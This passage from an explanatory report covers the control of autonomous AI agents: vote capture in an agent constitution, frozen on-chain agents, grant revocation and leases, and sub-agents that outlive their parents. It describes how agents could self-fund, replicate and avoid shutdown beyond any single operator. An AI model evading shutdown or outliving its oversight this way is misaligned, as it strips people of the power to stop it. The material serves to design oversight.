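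A proposal needs at least five sponsors. Agents debate the proposals for up to three rounds and then rank them all. The vote counts only if at least 60% of agents take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software then checks the winner against the top-level rules, including budget limits, and rejects it if it breaks any of them.

Each agent has one vote, so an owner who can add agents can gain votes. In an economy of 100 agents, a vote can be valid with 60 participants, and an owner who had registered 31 of them would then have a majority. Ruan and Zhang require a deposit for each agent and look for groups of agents with suspiciously similar rankings. They accept that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection. The system already records which human is responsible for each agent, so one vote per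 owner might be a simpler defence, although an owner could still register agents under other people's names.

A human Override Panel sits at the top and can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. It needs at least five members to make a decision, though seven are recommended, and members can't judge cases that involve their own agents. The separation of powers is only partial, because the panel that judges violations can also change the highest rules.

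Under Ruan and Zhang's formula, bribing enough members of a seven-member panel would cost about 71% of the value of the project at stake. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but a briber who gained the project's full value would still make a profit of about 29% of that value, and a captured panel could change the rules for every later project. They accept that no defence remains if the panel is compromised and most agents are hostile. They also assume that the built-in agents that register members and turn decisions into contracts are trustworthy.

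In Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment, agents vote every 20 rounds, or sooner if 20% of them ask for a session. Software can freeze suspicious work without waiting for a vote or the panel. The design can therefore stop an agent faster than it can fix the rule the agent exploited.

The April 2026 version of the paper has no experimental results. Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilot studies with mock contracts. Their main experiment will have 40 runs with 200 agents each, and a second will use up to 1,000. Halfway through each main run, they will add 15 hostile agents, five of which will submit identical rankings. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is the easiest kind of coordination to detect. A fixed program will stand in for the human panel, so the experiment won't show whether real members would be prompt, consistent or honest.

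Both work for the NetX Foundation, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) builds an earlier version of the design around a cryptocurrency called NETX. They may therefore have a financial interest in the design's success, which makes independent tests more important.

### Rules that nobody can change

The developer of a smart contract can permanently give up the power to change it. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes an experimental agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain, which is a tiny neural network, not a language model. The agent's secret key determines all 416 of its weights, the numbers that define how the network behaves. The blockchain rejects any step that uses different weights or lacks the key's signature. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the ability to change the programs that enforce these rules.

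Suzuki can no longer loosen the rules, even if bribed or tricked, but this also means nobody can correct a mistake. A thief who copies the key gains full control of the agent. The system cannot transfer the agent's identity to a new key, so the only remedy is to abandon the agent and start another.

An attacker could also target the information that the rules rely on. A designated "oracle" signs the outside information that the agent receives at each step, but the signature doesn't guarantee that the information is true.

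If the bookshop owner mistyped a limit in a frozen contract, the mistake would be permanent unless the contract had an expiry date. Smart contracts don't have to be frozen, though. A contract that its owner can upgrade gives her much the same control as an ordinary settings page, with a public record of each change.

### Why closing the gate doesn't stop existing agents

Refusing new helpers doesn't stop those already running. An owner who finds ten unauthorized helpers must also shut them down, and until she succeeds, she can limit the damage by disabling their grants.

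#### Revocation

The owner revokes a grant by adding it to a list of withdrawn grants, and the gate refuses later requests that depend on it. Reid and colleagues stress that a permission change during a long chain of delegated work has to interrupt the agents already working.

Revocation works only if whoever accepts a grant checks the revocation list. A seller that accepts a signed grant without contacting the owner's gate won't learn that the owner has withdrawn it. Reid and colleagues see no reliable way on the open internet to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead.

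#### Leases

A lease is a grant that lapses unless somebody renews it. Because it fails closed, it limits even an agent that has lost contact and cannot receive a revocation message.

Suppose each helper has a 30-minute lease and renews it every ten minutes. At any moment, it has between 20 and 30 minutes left. For a lease of length *L* and a renewal interval *r*:

- longest time an agent can use its lease after revocation = *L*
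- longest outage that every honest agent can survive = *L* − *r*

With these settings, a runaway helper can continue for up to 30 minutes, and an honest helper can keep working through an outage of up to 20 minutes. A one-minute lease would stop the runaway helper much sooner, but a one-minute outage would then stop every helper in the shop. Reid and colleagues also point out that frequent reissuing works poorly for long-running agents.

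The seller, the server company or a separate program on the server has to check the time and cut the helper off when its lease ends, because the helper can't be left to enforce the lease itself.

#### Stopping a whole subtree

Stopping a parent should usually stop all its descendants as well. The obvious method is to list them and end each one, but one of them may start another agent after the owner has made the list. The order of the steps therefore matters:

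1. Revoke the parent's grant, so that the gate refuses spawns, payments and renewals anywhere below it.
2. End the running agents, using the gate's record of which agent created which.
3. Compare the running processes with that record, and repeat until none of the descendants remain.
4. Keep their unspent budgets reserved until every lease has expired and all outstanding payments have settled.

If a child agent runs something essential, such as the shop's online orders, the owner has to issue it a new grant herself before she begins stopping agents. Stop requests should use the separate route that works even when the gate is broken.

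### A parent revoked at noon

Suppose the price-finder runs on a rented server. The owner lets the price database accept the price-finder's lease directly, for up to $5 of look-ups, so that work can continue during a short outage. The price-finder has a 30-minute lease and loses contact with the gate just before noon.

| Time | What happens | What the price-finder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 11:55 | The gate renews the lease until 12:25 | Everything in its grant |
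| 11:57 | The price-finder loses its connection to the gate | Buy up to $5 of look-ups |
| 12:00 | The owner revokes the stock agent's grant, which also revokes everything below it | Buy up to $5 of look-ups, because the database doesn't know about the revocation |
| 12:05 | The price-finder asks to renew its lease and gets no reply | Buy up to $5 of look-ups until 12:25 |
| 12:10 | It buys $3 of look-ups, and the database accepts the unexpired lease | Buy another $2 of look-ups |
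| 12:15 | It asks for a helper, but the request can't reach the gate, so no helper starts | Buy another $2 of look-ups |
| 12:25 | The lease lapses, the database refuses further requests, and a supervisor program on the server ends the price-finder | Nothing |

The revocation took 25 minutes to stop the price-finder's purchases, and the delay cost $3. If the gate had renewed the lease just before noon, the delay would have been almost 30 minutes. A slow clock at the database would have added a little more. If the connection had returned at 12:12, the gate could have sent the supervisor a command to stop the price-finder immediately.

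The supervisor matters because a program doesn't stop when its lease ends. Without the supervisor, the price-finder would keep running after 12:25 and could use any other password it had, or any money in its own wallet.

Leases must also follow the rule that a child's grant can't outlast its parent's. Suppose the price-finder could issue its own 30-minute leases while disconnected. At 12:24 it could give a child a lease until 12:54, and at 12:53 that child could do the same for another, so the family might never stop. Under attenuation, a lease the price-finder issued at 12:24 could last at most one minute, because its own lease ends at 12:25.

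### The Australian study on sub-agents that outlive their parent

Reid and colleagues treat orphaned sub-agents as a separate kind of failure, in which somebody terminates a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running without anyone in charge of them. They attribute this failure to poor tracking of agents' identities and lifetimes.

Their main preventive measure is recursive shutdown, in which a supervising agent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. They also recommend time limits, so that an orphan eventually shuts down without a signal. To limit the damage any remaining orphans can do, they suggest platform-wide caps on the number of sub-agents, their call rate and their resource use.

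If recursive shutdown relies on the parent to send the stop signal, a parent that has crashed or been compromised may never send it. The gate should therefore use its own records to send stop requests, with time limits as a backup. Reid and colleagues also recommend a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. Otherwise, the owner of five identical price-finders would struggle to tell which one had misbehaved.

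How far a shutdown can reach depends on where the agents operate. An organisation that controls every agent can apply all these measures itself. Companies that share a marketplace can agree to let its operator suspend their agents. But on the open internet, an agent might copy itself, rent computers and avoid shutdown. Reid and colleagues conclude that no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere.

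Server companies and wallet providers could still stop the copies that depend on them, but not copies elsewhere. Platform operators would have to act together to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought them together to arrange this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone's business.

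For an organisation considering such a deployment, the study suggests capping copies, resources and total spending, and using a model that isn't capable enough to sustain itself. Deciding which models meet that description is difficult, and the study leaves much of that work to AI developers and safety researchers. Its framework is based on existing research and consultation with industry rather than an experiment, so it can't show how often sub-agents outlive their parents or how well the recommended controls would work.

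### When no single operator can stop the agent

The agent can still be stopped even though Suzuki's programs are frozen. It can continue only while the blockchain works, its account holds enough money, a computer produces a proof for each step, and the oracle signs its inputs. The operator supplies the money, runs the computer and holds the oracle's key. Withholding any of these will eventually stop the agent.

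The agent's balance limits how long it can run, somewhat like a lease. In one run, the program deducted 10,000 lamports (tiny units of Solana's currency) at each of 168 steps. At that rate, the agent could have taken 32 more steps before its balance became too low. In a separate test, the blockchain rejected a step from an agent with too little money. But Suzuki points out that a third party could top up the account, so an operator can't rely on withholding money to stop an agent that someone else wants to keep running.

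Suzuki then considers what would happen if developers added several features that the agent currently lacks.

| Addition | Effect on the operator's control |
|---|---|
| Income, and the ability to spend it | The operator no longer controls the agent's funding |
| A key kept in secure hardware or split among several computers | The operator can no longer stop the agent by stopping one computer |
| A committee in place of the single oracle | The operator can no longer stop the agent by withholding one signature |
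| Replication | The agent can create children with the same independence |

Each addition has a reasonable purpose. Splitting the key, for example, protects it from theft. But together they would produce an agent that pays its own costs, copies itself and has no single operator who can halt it, though it would still depend on the blockchain.

Suzuki therefore treats a vote-to-pause mechanism as a prerequisite for combining income with replication. Members of the future oracle committee could vote to suspend an agent, blocking its further steps. Suzuki has not built this mechanism. Developers would need to include it before they freeze the programs, because nobody could add it afterwards.

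A committee's vote to pause an agent might not apply under other programs or on another blockchain, where the same key can register an agent. A captured committee could also refuse to pause a dangerous agent, or suspend an honest one to extort its owner.

Suzuki's warning comes from an analysis of the design. The experiments don't test it, because their agent neither earns nor reproduces. The warning still applies to more capable systems such as Automaton, which already combines most of these features. Moving Automatons from Conway's servers to several independent hosts would weaken an important safeguard.

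### What is advice, and what is binding?

The controls in the Australian study, such as recursive shutdown, time limits and caps, are advice. A business can use them as a checklist, but the study doesn't make them legal duties. The Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and Reid and colleagues state that they make no policy recommendations. Under the study's disclaimer, publication doesn't commit the Australian government to any course of action.

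Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, an industry standard for AI agents, makes it mandatory to log the chain of agents' actions. But a standard of this kind binds companies that adopt it or promise a customer that they will follow it, and doesn't automatically bind everyone else who runs an agent.

Companies that share a marketplace can bind themselves by contract to report incidents, test their agents together and provide monitoring data. The contract could also set how quickly each company must stop an agent after a warning. If the bookshop owner signed one, she would need to confirm that her lease lengths let her meet the deadline. She could not keep a promise to stop every agent within ten minutes if an agent had a 30-minute lease that nobody could cut short.

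General law may also impose duties, even if it never mentions child agents. Reid and colleagues write that current legal doctrine traces harm back to a person or organisation that bears obligations. If an organisation thinks it has shut down copies of an agent, they write, what those copies do is still attributable to whoever first deployed them. An owner therefore has good reason to keep records of her agents and a working way to stop them, even if no specific law requires an off switch.

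Reid and colleagues leave the details to lawyers and regulators, including how existing rules apply to agents and who is responsible when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm. It is also unsettled what should happen when an agent has no accountable owner. If the bookshop closed while a self-funded child agent was still running, there might be nobody left to revoke its grant or pay for any damage it caused.
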